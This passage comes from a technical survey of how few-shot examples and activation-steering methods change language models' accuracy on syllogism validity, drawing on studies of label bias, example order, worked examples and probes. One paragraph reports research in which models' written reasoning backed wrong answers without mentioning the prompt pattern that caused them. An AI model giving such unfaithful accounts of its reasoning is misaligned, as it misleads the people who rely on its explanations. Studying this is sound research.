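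With few-shot examples, the model's weights determine both e and the share λ from their text, and λ always lies between 0 and 1. With steering, the researcher chooses the vector and can give α any size and either sign. Examples also multiply the question's contribution by 1 − λ, which shrinks it, whereas steering adds to the activation without scaling it down.

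## How examples can lower accuracy

Correctly solved examples can cause a model to make new errors, because the labels in a prompt influence its next answer regardless of the question. This influence could explain why the content effect rose in most of the models that Valentino and colleagues tested. Researchers had measured the same influence in GPT-3 years earlier.

### The pull of the labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3 on tasks such as classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The models favoured the label that appeared most often among the examples (majority-label bias) and the label nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). They also favoured words that are common in ordinary text (common-token bias). For example, when GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book"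 11 times as often as "artist".

On those topics, one example was worse than none. Average accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9% because the model kept repeating the example's label.

A prompt with four solved syllogisms shows how these pulls could affect a judgement of validity:

| Argument | Label |
|---|---|
| All roses are flowers. All flowers are plants. So all roses are plants. | valid |
| No fish are mammals. All trout are fish. So no trout are mammals. | valid |
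| All poets are lamps. All lamps are metals. So all poets are metals. | valid |
| All cats are animals. Some animals are pets. So some cats are pets. | invalid |

Every label is correct, and the last two arguments are belief-conflict items, which show that an absurd conclusion can follow from its premises and that a true one may not. But three of the four labels are "valid", which biases the model's next answer towards "valid", while the last label, "invalid", biases it towards "invalid".

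GPT-3 could favour the last example's label even when another label was more common in the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the version with 2.7 billion parameters answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive. If the invalid argument came first in the syllogism prompt, "valid" would be both the most common label and the last one, so both effects would favour it. Half of all random draws of four examples from a balanced set have a three-to-one split.

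### How a label shift can look like a stronger bias

Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases usually shift answer probabilities in a simple way. Such a shift can increase the content effect without making the model rely more on plausibility.

Suppose a model leans towards the right answer on all four kinds of syllogism, but less strongly when belief and logic conflict. Its examples then triple the odds of "valid" for every question. The numbers are invented:

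| Kind of argument | Odds of "valid" to "invalid", no examples | Odds with examples | Answer with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | valid (right) |
| Valid, implausible | 3 to 2 | 9 to 2 | valid (right) |
| Invalid, plausible | 2 to 3 | 2 to 1 | valid (wrong) |
| Invalid, implausible | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | invalid (right) |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The content effect, as Bertolazzi and colleagues define it, rises from 0 to ½ × [(100 − 100) + (100 − 0)] = 50 points. Yet a plausible conclusion still makes the odds of "valid" six times as high, as it did without examples. The shift changes the answers only for invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, because they were closest to the boundary.

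Zhao and colleagues measured such a shift by replacing the question with an empty input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label 50%, but after one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. To correct the shift, they divided each label's probability for a real question by its probability for the empty input, a method they call contextual calibration. In the invented case, an empty input would get odds of 3 to 1, and dividing by 3 would restore every argument's original odds.

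Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which suggests that the models could often still tell the classes apart and that the examples had shifted the models' threshold for choosing one answer over the other.

### The same examples in a different order

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four film-review examples, two for each label. Accuracy was above 85% with some orders and about 50%, no better than guessing, with others. With most of the bad prompts, the model gave one answer far too often. Calibration helped, but accuracy still varied widely between orders, so a uniform shift toward one answer can't fully explain the differences.

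An order of examples that worked well for one model could work badly for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Accuracy varied less in larger models, but only on some tasks. In the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on separating subjective sentences from objective ones.

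The order of the examples made much less difference on a task closer to judging validity, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 48.6% on it, and its best orders reached only 53.4%, compared with 52.7% for always giving the more common answer. On film reviews, the best orders raised the same model's accuracy from 78.0% to 89.8%. Order seems to matter most when a model can do the task but is easily led into errors.

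Lu and colleagues also found a way to order the examples without more labelled data. They had the model write its own test questions, then favoured orders that spread its answers evenly over the labels. This improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average.

### Label effects in newer models

*Order Matters* (2025) reports that example order still has a significant effect and that orders that work well everywhere are difficult to find.

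However, the majority label in the prompt seems to have less influence on models that are larger or trained to follow instructions. Cramér's V measures this influence on a scale from 0, when the label has no connection with the model's answer, to 1, when it determines the answer. In one multilingual model family given four film-review examples, V was 0.33 for the 2-billion-parameter base model and 0.12 for the 7-billion-parameter one. It was only 0.04 and 0.01 for the versions trained to follow instructions.

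Those low values seem to conflict with the syllogism experiment, where even instruction-trained models did badly with examples. Task difficulty may explain the difference. If a model gives odds of 99 to 1 that a glowing review is positive, a threefold shift against the right answer still leaves odds of 33 to 1. The odds in validity judgements are often much closer to even, so the same shift would change more answers.

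Stronger models can also come to favour one label heavily on hard tasks. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two older commercial models, could infer students' learning preferences from their conversations with an AI. With labelled examples, GPT-4o correctly identified 112 of 114 "sensing" learners but none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. Its accuracy was about 73%, slightly lower than if it had labelled everyone "sensing".

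The examples strengthened a preference that both models already showed without them. When GPT-4o classified learners as active or reflective, the examples instead reversed its preference. The results don't show whether these changes came from the number of examples with each label, their order or something else in the examples.

### Copying an earlier answer

Majority-label and recency bias both involve repeating an earlier answer, and GPT-3 did this even when the answer was a specific fact. Zhao and colleagues had the 2.7-billion-parameter version complete sentences such as "Obama was born in" after showing it four completed examples. It repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2% of the time, although only 24.7% of the correct answers were repeats. It overused the last two answers by 14 to 16 percentage points each and the first two by about 8.

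Induction heads are probably part of the reason examples can lower accuracy. These attention heads, studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022), find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. In a few-shot prompt where every example ends with "The argument is logically valid" or "The argument is logically invalid", such a head could match the last "logically" to the earlier ones and raise the probability of the labels that followed them, even if the new argument has a different form.

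Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for this kind of copying when the labels in the prompt were wrong. They decoded the model's intermediate prediction at each layer. In early layers, the predictions were similar with correct and incorrect examples, but after a certain layer the accuracy with incorrect examples fell. They traced part of this fall to attention heads in late layers that copied the false labels, and disabling those heads made the fall smaller.

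The syllogism prompts contained correct labels, so such heads had no false labels to copy. But a label that is correct for one argument can be wrong for the next. Copying would be an obvious danger when two arguments share nearly all their words, as the valid and invalid arguments about apples and fruits do. Nobody appears to have checked whether copying heads caused errors in that experiment.

### Examples that teach a false pattern

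Examples can also suggest a rule that fits all of them but fails on the test question. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023), a report on a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, describes a case called hindsight neglect. In this task, the model has to say whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds.

A bet with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $500 has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −$41, so taking it is a mistake even if the person happens to win. In the few-shot examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model could explain all the labels by the outcome alone. In the test questions, the outcome was misleading, as it is when someone wins the bet above. Larger models did worse over much of the range that McKenzie and colleagues tested, apparently because they were better at picking up the false pattern.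 According to OpenAI's technical report (2023), GPT-4 reversed this trend.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always "(A)", a pattern unrelated to the content of the questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then became more likely to choose "(A)" when another option was right, even though they wrote out their reasoning first. That reasoning supported the wrong option and almost never mentioned the pattern. Written reasoning therefore doesn't reliably prevent errors that come from the examples.

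### Worked examples for models that already show their working

Worked examples, which show the steps as well as the answer, once greatly improved models' arithmetic, but many newer models write out their steps without being prompted to.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three such models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Mathstral 7B has special training in mathematics, while Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are general models. The examples came either from the people who wrote the dataset or from the model itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the best result from 1 to 16 examples:

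| Model | No examples | No examples, "Let's think step by step" | Human-written examples | The model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 77.7 |

Mathstral's accuracy fell by almost 10 points with human-written examples, even though the comparison uses the best of several set-ups, which favours the examples. Qwen lost one point, based on the paper's results table, which lists its best score with human-written examples as 87.6%. The paper's text gives that score as 83.4%, which would be a loss of five points. Llama gained 13 points, but the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy slightly more.

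Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example guides the model by showing how to break a problem into steps. It also distracts the model, which has to imitate an unfamiliar style and format and may pick up irrelevant details. A model that can already break up the problem gains little from the guidance but is still distracted.

Mathstral's results fit this account well, since nearly all of its loss in accuracy disappeared when the examples were in its own style. But the human solutions may also have been shorter than Mathstral's own, in which case imitating them would leave the model fewer steps to work out the answer.

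Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reached a similar conclusion with more models, including Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and the harder MATH problem set, and tried several methods of choosing eight worked examples. For the stronger models, the examples mostly left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Llama 3.2 1B and two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and the first Qwen, improved significantly with examples.

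The content of the examples often had little effect on the strong models' accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", accuracy hardly fell in most settings. Worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, led to higher accuracy than ordinary ones but rarely beat a prompt without examples.

Llama 3.1 8B gained 13 points from examples in one study but almost nothing in the study by Cheng and colleagues. This is probably because every prompt in the Cheng study, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step, so the examples weren't needed to prompt that reasoning.

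None of the models that answered the questions in these two studies had been trained for long reasoning, as DeepSeek-R1 was. DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy with examples in the shoot-outs, but that is too little evidence to generalize about such models.

### Errors that come from the marking

The scoring method can make examples look better or worse than they are. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same solutions twice, once by having a program look for the final answer in the dataset's own format and once by asking the model to state its answer as a single number. With one human-written example and no formatting instruction, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 3.0% by the first method and 86.9% by the second.

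With 16 examples, the scores were 81.1% and 84.5%. Adding examples made Qwen's arithmetic slightly worse, but its format-based score rose sharply, mainly because the model had learned where to put the answer.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar flaw in widely used software for testing models. The software took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it often misread replies to prompts without examples, because those replies put the answer in a box. After they corrected this, the prompts without examples scored highest.

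Llama 3.1 8B had the same trouble with format. Even with four examples, the strict method could not read 10% of its arithmetic replies, so unreadable replies are a more credible explanation for part of its sharp drop in accuracy on syllogisms. The problem may have been smaller on syllogisms, however, because a one-word verdict is easier to read than an arithmetic solution.

### Tasks where examples helped

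*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested the effect of giving four examples to GPT-5.2 (called GPT-5 in the results table) and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The models classified news, questions, film reviews, irony and sarcasm, either directly or after written reasoning. Accuracy rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, task and answering method. The average gain was 1.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.7 for Qwen3-8B, and the largest was 13.6.

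Examples lowered accuracy in only one case, by 3 points, when Qwen3-8B sorted questions by type without written reasoning. The model's largest gains were on irony and sarcasm. Without examples or reasoning, its accuracy on sarcasm was only 32%, worse than chance, and examples raised it to 44%. The model was probably giving one answer far too often. If so, a label shift from examples can correct an existing bias as well as create one.

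*LogicDiff* (Aman, 2026) reports an even larger gain for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank text and fills in its tokens in any order. The model scored 22.0% on GSM8K without examples and 70.0% with eight worked examples.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model could write up to 512 tokens with examples and only 256 without. Some of the failures without examples may have been solutions cut off by the limit. But the limit can't explain all of them, since Aman raised the score to 60.7% within 256 tokens by making the model fill in premises before conclusions. Forcing this order didn't improve the score further when the model had examples. Aman concludes that the examples had already shown the model a suitable order.

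### When examples help and when they harm

Examples seem to help when they supply something missing from both the model and the rest of the prompt. They probably gave LLaDA an order for its steps, and they gave Llama 3.1 8B a cue to write steps at all. One short phrase helped Llama as much as the human-written examples did, so such a phrase may give the same help without the distraction of examples.

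A model's strength alone doesn't determine whether examples help it. GPT-5.2 gained a little accuracy in all ten of its settings, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the smallest models in the syllogism experiment, lost about 24 points. A weak model has more to learn from examples, but it also seems more likely to follow their labels instead of the question.

Examples could add little to the syllogism prompts, which already specified validity as the criterion and ended with an unfinished sentence that showed the model how to answer. The models still needed a way to judge validity without being swayed by whether a conclusion was believable, and an example with only a label doesn't show one. Most randomly drawn sets of examples also contain more of one label than the other. On conflict items, the model often favors one answer only slightly, so a small bias from this imbalance can change its answer.

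Contextual calibration could test this explanation by using an empty question to measure how far the labels bias the model toward one answer, then removing that bias. If the labels lowered accuracy, this correction should restore much of what was lost. If accuracy stayed low, the examples must have affected more than the balance between the two answers.

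## How steering vectors are built and applied

Steering changes the activations from which a model computes its label probabilities, whereas contextual calibration adjusts the probabilities afterwards. Researchers have tried four main steering methods on syllogisms. Contrastive activation addition and the task-difference vector each add a fixed vector, which carries no information about the particular argument. With conditional steering and Abstractors, what is added depends on the argument's activations. These two methods have produced the highest accuracies, but some of that accuracy may come from a trained classifier rather than the model's own reasoning.

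### Contrastive activation addition

The static steering that Valentino and colleagues compared with four examples is a form of contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs arguments whose validity is known and a model that gets some of them wrong. The researchers add α times this vector to the last token's activation:

steering vector = mean activation (right answers) − mean activation (wrong answers)

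The general formula averages over pairs of inputs, one that leads to the desired behaviour and one that leads to the opposite. In this experiment, the right and wrong answers come from different arguments, so the two groups can differ in other ways, such as how many valid arguments each contains. Accurate models also give few wrong answers to average. A model that is right on 89% of 2,400 arguments gives only about 260.

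A small example shows what ends up in the vector. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The model answers "valid" if the first number is above zero and "invalid" if it is below. The second number is higher when the model has worked through the argument properly. The model has judged 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments and answers "invalid" too often:

| Group | Arguments | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
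| Valid, answered "valid" (right) | 40 | (3, 3) |
| Invalid, answered "invalid" (right) | 80 | (−3, 3) |
| Valid, answered "invalid" (wrong) | 60 | (−1, 1) |
| Invalid, answered "valid" (wrong) | 20 | (1, 1) |

For the right answers, the first number averages (40 × 3 − 80 × 3) / 120 = −1, so the mean activation is (−1, 3). For the wrong answers, it averages (−60 × 1 + 20 × 1) / 80 = −0.5, so the mean activation is (−0.5, 1). The steering vector is the first mean minus the second, (−0.5, 2).

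The researchers want the component of 2 because it separates good reasoning from bad. The component of −0.5 comes from the model's label bias, and with a positive α it pushes the model towards "invalid" on every argument.

### Why one strength trades one error for another

The vector in the example would behave like those of Valentino and colleagues, for which a negative α generally helped on valid arguments and a positive α on invalid ones. The table follows four arguments close to the boundary and shows the first number of each activation after steering:

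| Argument | No steering | α = 1 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.3 (right) | −0.2 (wrong) | 0.8 (right) |
| Valid | −0.3 (wrong) | −0.8 (wrong) | 0.2 (right) |
| Invalid | 0.3 (wrong) | −0.2 (right) | 0.8 (wrong) |
| Invalid | −0.3 (right) | −0.8 (right) | 0.2 (wrong) |

The model gets two of the four right at every strength, and α only determines which two. A fixed shift like this raises accuracy when most of the errors near the boundary are of one kind, as they are in a model with a label bias. It doesn't help when the errors are evenly divided, which may be why no strength helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B.

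A fixed steering vector is particularly ill-suited to correcting the content effect because the effect causes errors in both directions. The model needs to be steered towards "valid" when a valid argument has an absurd conclusion, and towards "invalid" when an invalid argument has a believable one.

In a real model, later layers use the whole activation, so the part of the vector that represents good reasoning could help with both kinds of argument. That part can't have dominated in Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen 2.5 7B, though, because the best strength for both was negative.

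### The task-difference vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues built a vector without sorting answers into right and wrong. They took the validity and plausibility tasks from their study of the overlap, averaged the last token's activation over all the prompts for each task, and subtracted:

task-difference vector = mean activation (validity task) − mean activation (plausibility task)

The vector should represent what is specific to judging validity. Adding it while the model judges an argument should then move the model away from judging plausibility. Adding it unchanged was not enough to remove the bias, so Bertolazzi and colleagues tried multiplying it by 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and settled on 1.5. The results without written reasoning were:

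| Model | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 | 81.62 | 82.21 | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 86.54 | 96.70 (uncertain) | 0.213 | 0.043 |

The 96.70% needs checking because it matches the accuracy that the paper's main results table gives for Qwen3-14B with chain of thought, which is the average of the four chain-of-thought accuracies listed there. An appendix gives 98.47% for the same condition. The match could be a coincidence, or the figure could have ended up in the steering table by mistake. Bertolazzi and colleagues say that steering improved this model's accuracy, so only the size of the gain is in doubt.

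The figures for Qwen2.5-32B are less impressive than the fall in its content effect suggests. In this study, overall accuracy is the plain average of the accuracies on the four kinds of argument. Accuracy on belief-consistent items is therefore the overall figure plus half the content effect, and accuracy on belief-conflict items is the overall figure minus half. This gives:

| Qwen2.5-32B | Before | After |
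|---|---|---|
| Belief-consistent items | 99.0 | 85.8 |
| Belief-conflict items | 64.2 | 78.6 |

The model gained about 14 points on problems where belief and logic disagreed and lost about 13 where they agreed. Its errors were more evenly spread, but it made nearly as many as before.

A label shift could even account for the whole change. Suppose the steered model accepted every valid argument, and its accuracy on invalid ones fell from 67.5% to 57.2% when the conclusion was plausible and from 98.0% to 71.6% when it was implausible. Its overall accuracy would be 82.2% and its content effect 0.072, which match the published results. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report the four accuracies after steering, and their score doesn't account for label bias, so this is only a possibility.

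It is also unclear how the vector would separate validity from plausibility. Suppose two arguments differ only in how believable their conclusions are, and have the activations (2, 5) and (1, 3). Adding (4, −1) to both gives (6, 4) and (5, 2). The difference between them is still (1, 2), so all the information about plausibility remains at that layer. Any separation must happen in later layers, which may respond differently to the shifted activations. The vector might make them process the prompt more as a logic question, which would resemble the task recognition that few-shot examples can cause.

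The vector also includes differences in format between the two tasks. A validity prompt contains two premises and asks for "valid" or "invalid", whereas a plausibility prompt contains one statement and asks for "true" or "false". A better control would use the same full arguments for both tasks, asking whether the conclusion follows in one and whether it is true in the other.

Tuning the vector requires labels, although building it does not. For each model, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the layer that reduced the content effect most without losing more than 5% of the original accuracy. They mention no separate validation set for this search. A lucky choice of layer could have improved the results somewhat, but is very unlikely to explain a fall of 0.276. They report that the method also worked on their other eight models, often bringing the content effect close to zero.

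### Conditional steering

If valid and invalid arguments need to be steered in opposite directions, the sign of α has to depend on the argument. To do this, Valentino and colleagues adapted conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues (2025) developed to control when a model refuses a request. The original method adds a steering vector only when the input's activation is similar enough to a stored "condition vector". The adapted version always adds the vector and uses the condition to set the sign of α.

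The researchers average the activations of the valid training arguments to get one condition vector and those of the invalid arguments to get another. For a new argument, they compare the last token's activation with both vectors by the absolute value of cosine similarity. They still steer with the contrastive vector, but scale it by −α if the "valid" condition vector is the better match and by α otherwise.

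Averaging all the valid arguments into one vector discards the differences between them. K-CAST, a version that Valentino and colleagues introduced, keeps every training activation with its label instead. It then works like this:

1. Compute the new argument's activation.
2. Find the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Let them vote, with +1 for each valid argument and −1 for each invalid one.
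4. Steer according to the majority:

new activation = old activation − vote × α × steering vector

The vote is +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. If k is 5 and the nearest arguments are three valid ones and two invalid ones, the total is +1, so the vote is +1, or "valid". For the valid argument in the earlier example whose first number was −0.3, steering with α = 1 and a vote of +1 changes that number to −0.3 − 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = 0.2, and the model's answer becomes "valid". With correct votes, the model would judge all four arguments in that example correctly, which no fixed α could achieve.

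Valentino and colleagues tested both versions on the two models that static steering had failed to improve. The content effect is on their own scale, which includes label bias:

| Model | Steering | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 77.79 | 17.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CAST | 81.04 | 15.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 92.60 | 4.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | None | 85.29 | 7.12 |
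| Qwen 2.5 3B | CAST | 85.86 | 4.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | K-CAST | 85.28 | 5.19 |

K-CAST raised Llama's accuracy by almost 15 points and cut its measured content effect by about three quarters. Qwen's content effect also fell, but its accuracy barely changed. Either the votes were not much better than Qwen's own answers, or the steering was too weak to change many of those answers.

### Does the vote supply the answer?

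K-CAST first classifies an argument as valid or invalid, then steers the model toward that answer. One objection is that this is a trained classifier with a language model attached. The classifier learns from 2,400 labelled arguments which activations go with valid arguments, and the model outputs the classifier's result. On this view, a rise from 77.79% to 92.60% is weak evidence of how well Llama reasons.

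Valentino and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the vote itself, which is a needed control. If the push were strong enough to decide every answer, the steered model would be as accurate as the vote. A weaker push would decide some answers and leave the rest to the model. For instance, a vote that was right 95% of the time and decided 70% of the answers, with the model right on 87% of the rest, would also produce 92.6%. Steered accuracy clearly above the vote's would show that the model was contributing something of its own. If the two were equal, using the vote as the answer would be just as accurate as steering.

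Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, give the classifier's accuracy for a closely related method. They trained a linear probe on English syllogisms to predict validity from a model's activations. They also computed a centroid for each class, which is the average activation of the arguments that the model had judged correctly. For a new argument, the probe picks the class and steering moves the activation towards its centroid:

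new activation = old activation + α × (centroid of the predicted class − old activation)

At α = 1 this would replace the activation with the centroid, which contains nothing about the argument except the probe's verdict. The results in English, in per cent, were:

| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Steered accuracy | Steered accuracy where the probe was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
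| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.06 | 97.34 | 97.30 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.70 | 97.37 | 89.63 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.95 | 93.20 | 92.45 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.87 | 91.69 | 87.41 | 100 |

No steered model was more accurate than its probe. Whenever the probe was right, the steered model was also right, even though the unsteered models had got 22% to 41% of the arguments wrong. When the researchers used the English probe on nine other languages, its accuracy fell in every model, and so did the steered model's accuracy. Maraia and colleagues acknowledge that the probe limits the method in those languages.

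Gemma's steered accuracy is almost 8 points lower than its probe's, which couldn't happen if the steered model were right on every argument the probe classified correctly. The researchers may have measured the two on different layers or different splits of the data. Even so, the steered models were mostly reproducing the probe's classifications, so the objection holds for this method. K-CAST works in a similar way, so the same is probably true of much of Llama 3.2 3B's improvement, but confirming that would require the vote's accuracy.

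The probe's only input is the activations that the model computed from the argument. If a simple linear classifier can read the answer from Qwen's activations 97% of the time while Qwen answers correctly 78% of the time, Qwen sometimes has the information it needs and fails to use it. Steering then corrects how the model uses what it has already computed. Maraia and colleagues take this view and describe their methods as amplifying an ability that the model already has, which steering could not create. A theorem prover, by contrast, would do all the logic outside the model.

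But a model's activations can contain enough information to work out whether an argument is valid without the model having judged it. A model that has only read an argument will have activations that reflect its quantifiers and the order of its terms. The arguments in these datasets come from only 24 logical patterns, so with enough labelled cases, a classifier could learn which patterns go with "valid". The link between pattern and validity would then come from the labels rather than from the model. A nearest-neighbour vote is especially likely to work this way, because the most similar stored arguments may well share the new argument's pattern.

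Maraia and colleagues checked whether their method depended on exact wording by rephrasing the test arguments, so that "All celestial bodies are stars" became "Every single celestial body is a star". Accuracy with centroid steering fell by 4 to 9 points but stayed 16 to 24 points above the unsteered models. The classifier therefore relies on more than surface wording. But rephrasing doesn't change the logical pattern, so the test can't show whether the classifier is judging validity or only recognising patterns it has seen before. To find out, researchers would have to leave some patterns out of the labelled data entirely and test the classifier and the steered model on those alone.

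### Abstractors

Another way to remove the influence of content is to make the model process an argument in ordinary words as if it were written with letters. Unlike "All flowers need water", "All X need Y" is neither believable nor absurd, so its plausibility couldn't mislead the model. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, tries to do this with Abstractors, small neural networks that take the activation of an argument in ordinary words and predict the activation of the same argument written with letters.

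The training data were 2,780 English syllogisms, each paired with a lettered version. The researchers trained one Abstractor for each of five or six neighbouring layers, such as layers 21 to 25 in Gemma 2 9B. They chose layers where the activations of valid and invalid lettered arguments were furthest apart.

Training begins by picking two lettered arguments for each worded one. The first is a target to imitate. If the model judged the argument's own lettered version correctly, that version is the target. Otherwise the researchers take the most similar lettered argument that the model did judge correctly, with the same logical pattern if possible and always with the same validity. The second is a counterexample, the most similar correctly judged argument with the opposite validity. The network then learns to minimise a loss with three parts:

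loss = (1 − similarity to target) + 0.75 × max(0, similarity to counterexample − 0.2) + (error in length)²

"Similarity" means cosine similarity. The first term pulls the prediction's direction towards the target's, the second pushes it away from the counterexample's if the two are too similar, and the third makes the prediction's length match the target's.

To judge a new argument, the model has to process it twice. On the first pass, the Abstractors read the last token's activation at each chosen layer and compute their predictions. On the second, the researchers blend those predictions into the activations of the argument's tokens:

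new activation = (1 − αₜ) × old activation + αₜ × predicted activation

The weight αₜ rises steadily from 0 at the first token of the argument to a maximum of α at the last. If α is 0.5, a token halfway through gets a weight of 0.25. At the last token, where the weight is 0.5, an original activation of (1, 4) and a predicted activation of (−3, 2) blend to (−1, 3). The researchers tried maximum weights from 0.1 to 1 and kept the best one for each model on an English validation set. Unlike the steering vectors described so far, the predicted activation can differ for each argument.

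The study's main measure is bias-penalised accuracy:

bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − |accuracy on belief-consistent items − accuracy on belief-conflict items|)

A model that is right on 95% of belief-consistent items and 65% of belief-conflict items has an accuracy of 80% if the two types are equally common. The gap between the two accuracies is 0.30, so its bias-penalised accuracy is 80 × (1 − 0.30) = 56. A model that follows plausibility alone scores 0, and one that always answers "valid" scores 50. The measure is never higher than ordinary accuracy.

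Steering raised the average on English arguments from 58.1 to 97.0. The table also includes the models' unsteered scores on the lettered arguments:

| Model | Worded arguments, unsteered | Lettered arguments, unsteered | Worded arguments, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 | 83.2 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.3 | 88.7 | 97.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 83.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4 | 93.3 | 97.0 |
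| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 85.0 | 96.1 |
| Ministral 14B | 63.9 | 84.5 | 97.6 |
| Average | 58.1 | 86.4 | 97.0 |

These gains are large, but bias-penalised accuracy makes them look larger than ordinary accuracy would. Qwen 2.5 7B gained about 45 points of bias-penalised accuracy and 15 points of ordinary accuracy. The bias-penalised measure doesn't exaggerate how accurate the steered models were, since their ordinary accuracy must be at least as high.

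### Scores above the lettered arguments

Replacing the words with letters, without steering, raises average accuracy from 58.1 to 86.4. That accounts for 28 of the 39 points, as one would expect if content was the main problem. The other 11 points are harder to explain. Steered accuracy was higher than accuracy on lettered arguments in all six models, by between 4% and 17%, even though the paper treats accuracy on lettered arguments as an upper bound. If an Abstractor only made a worded argument resemble its lettered version, the two accuracies should be about the same.

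The paper attributes this to reduced noise, and a network trained on many arguments may smooth out accidental features of individual ones. The way the researchers chose the targets suggests another explanation. Mistral 7B judged every valid lettered argument correctly but only about 71% of the invalid ones, so it was biased toward answering "valid" even without content. Whenever it misjudged a lettered version, the researchers replaced that version with an argument of the same validity that it had judged correctly. The Abstractor therefore learned to move invalid arguments to activations where Mistral answers "invalid", including arguments whose lettered versions Mistral would have called valid.

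To do this with a new argument, the network has to detect from the activation whether the argument is valid. It receives no label at that point, but validity labels determined every target and counterexample in its training. It can act as a classifier without explicitly outputting a validity label, so the objection to K-CAST applies here too.

Two further results in the paper support this reading. A separate classifier trained on the same kind of activations identified validity in English with about 95% accuracy, close to what the steered models achieved. When the researchers trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments and used the true label to choose between them, accuracy was about 100% in six widely used languages other than English. They conclude that the transformation works and that the only difficulty is telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But that is the task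 the model was supposed to perform, so correct answers that depend on being given the label are not evidence of better reasoning.

Maraia and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because they tested whether lettered targets were needed at all. Besides moving activations towards a class centroid, they trained two kinds of network to predict lettered activations, with the probe again choosing the class. Their accuracies on English arguments, in per cent, were:

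| Model | Towards the class centroid | Towards lettered activations, first network | Towards lettered activations, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.30 | 96.87 | 97.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.63 | 81.99 | 79.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.45 | 88.89 | 84.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.41 | 51.24 | 61.89 |

The centroid did best in every model, though for Qwen the difference is negligible. In these experiments, abstraction added nothing to a push towards the class that the probe had chosen. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first network was right only 47% of the time even when the probe had picked the correct class. Maraia and colleagues suspect that the relationship between worded and lettered activations in Llama is too irregular for a network to learn, and they note that the unsteered model also did poorly on lettered arguments. None of the six models in the later Abstractor experiments is a Llama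 model.

Researchers could separate the effects of abstraction and classification by training Abstractors without validity labels. They would always use an argument's own lettered version as the target, whether or not the model had judged the argument correctly, and would drop the counterexamples. If bias-penalised accuracy still rose from 58 to about 86, removing the content would be enough to explain most of the improvement. The gap between that result and 97 would measure how much the labels had contributed.

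## Comparisons on more equal terms

In the syllogism experiment, steering learned from 2,400 labelled arguments, while the few-shot prompt contained four. Steering's lead could therefore come mostly from the extra labels rather than from changing activations. Testing this requires giving the same labelled cases to a method that changes activations and to one that doesn't. Researchers have compared activation methods this way with few-shot prompting, mostly on tasks other than logic, and with fine-tuning on syllogisms.

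### The same examples in the prompt and as a vector

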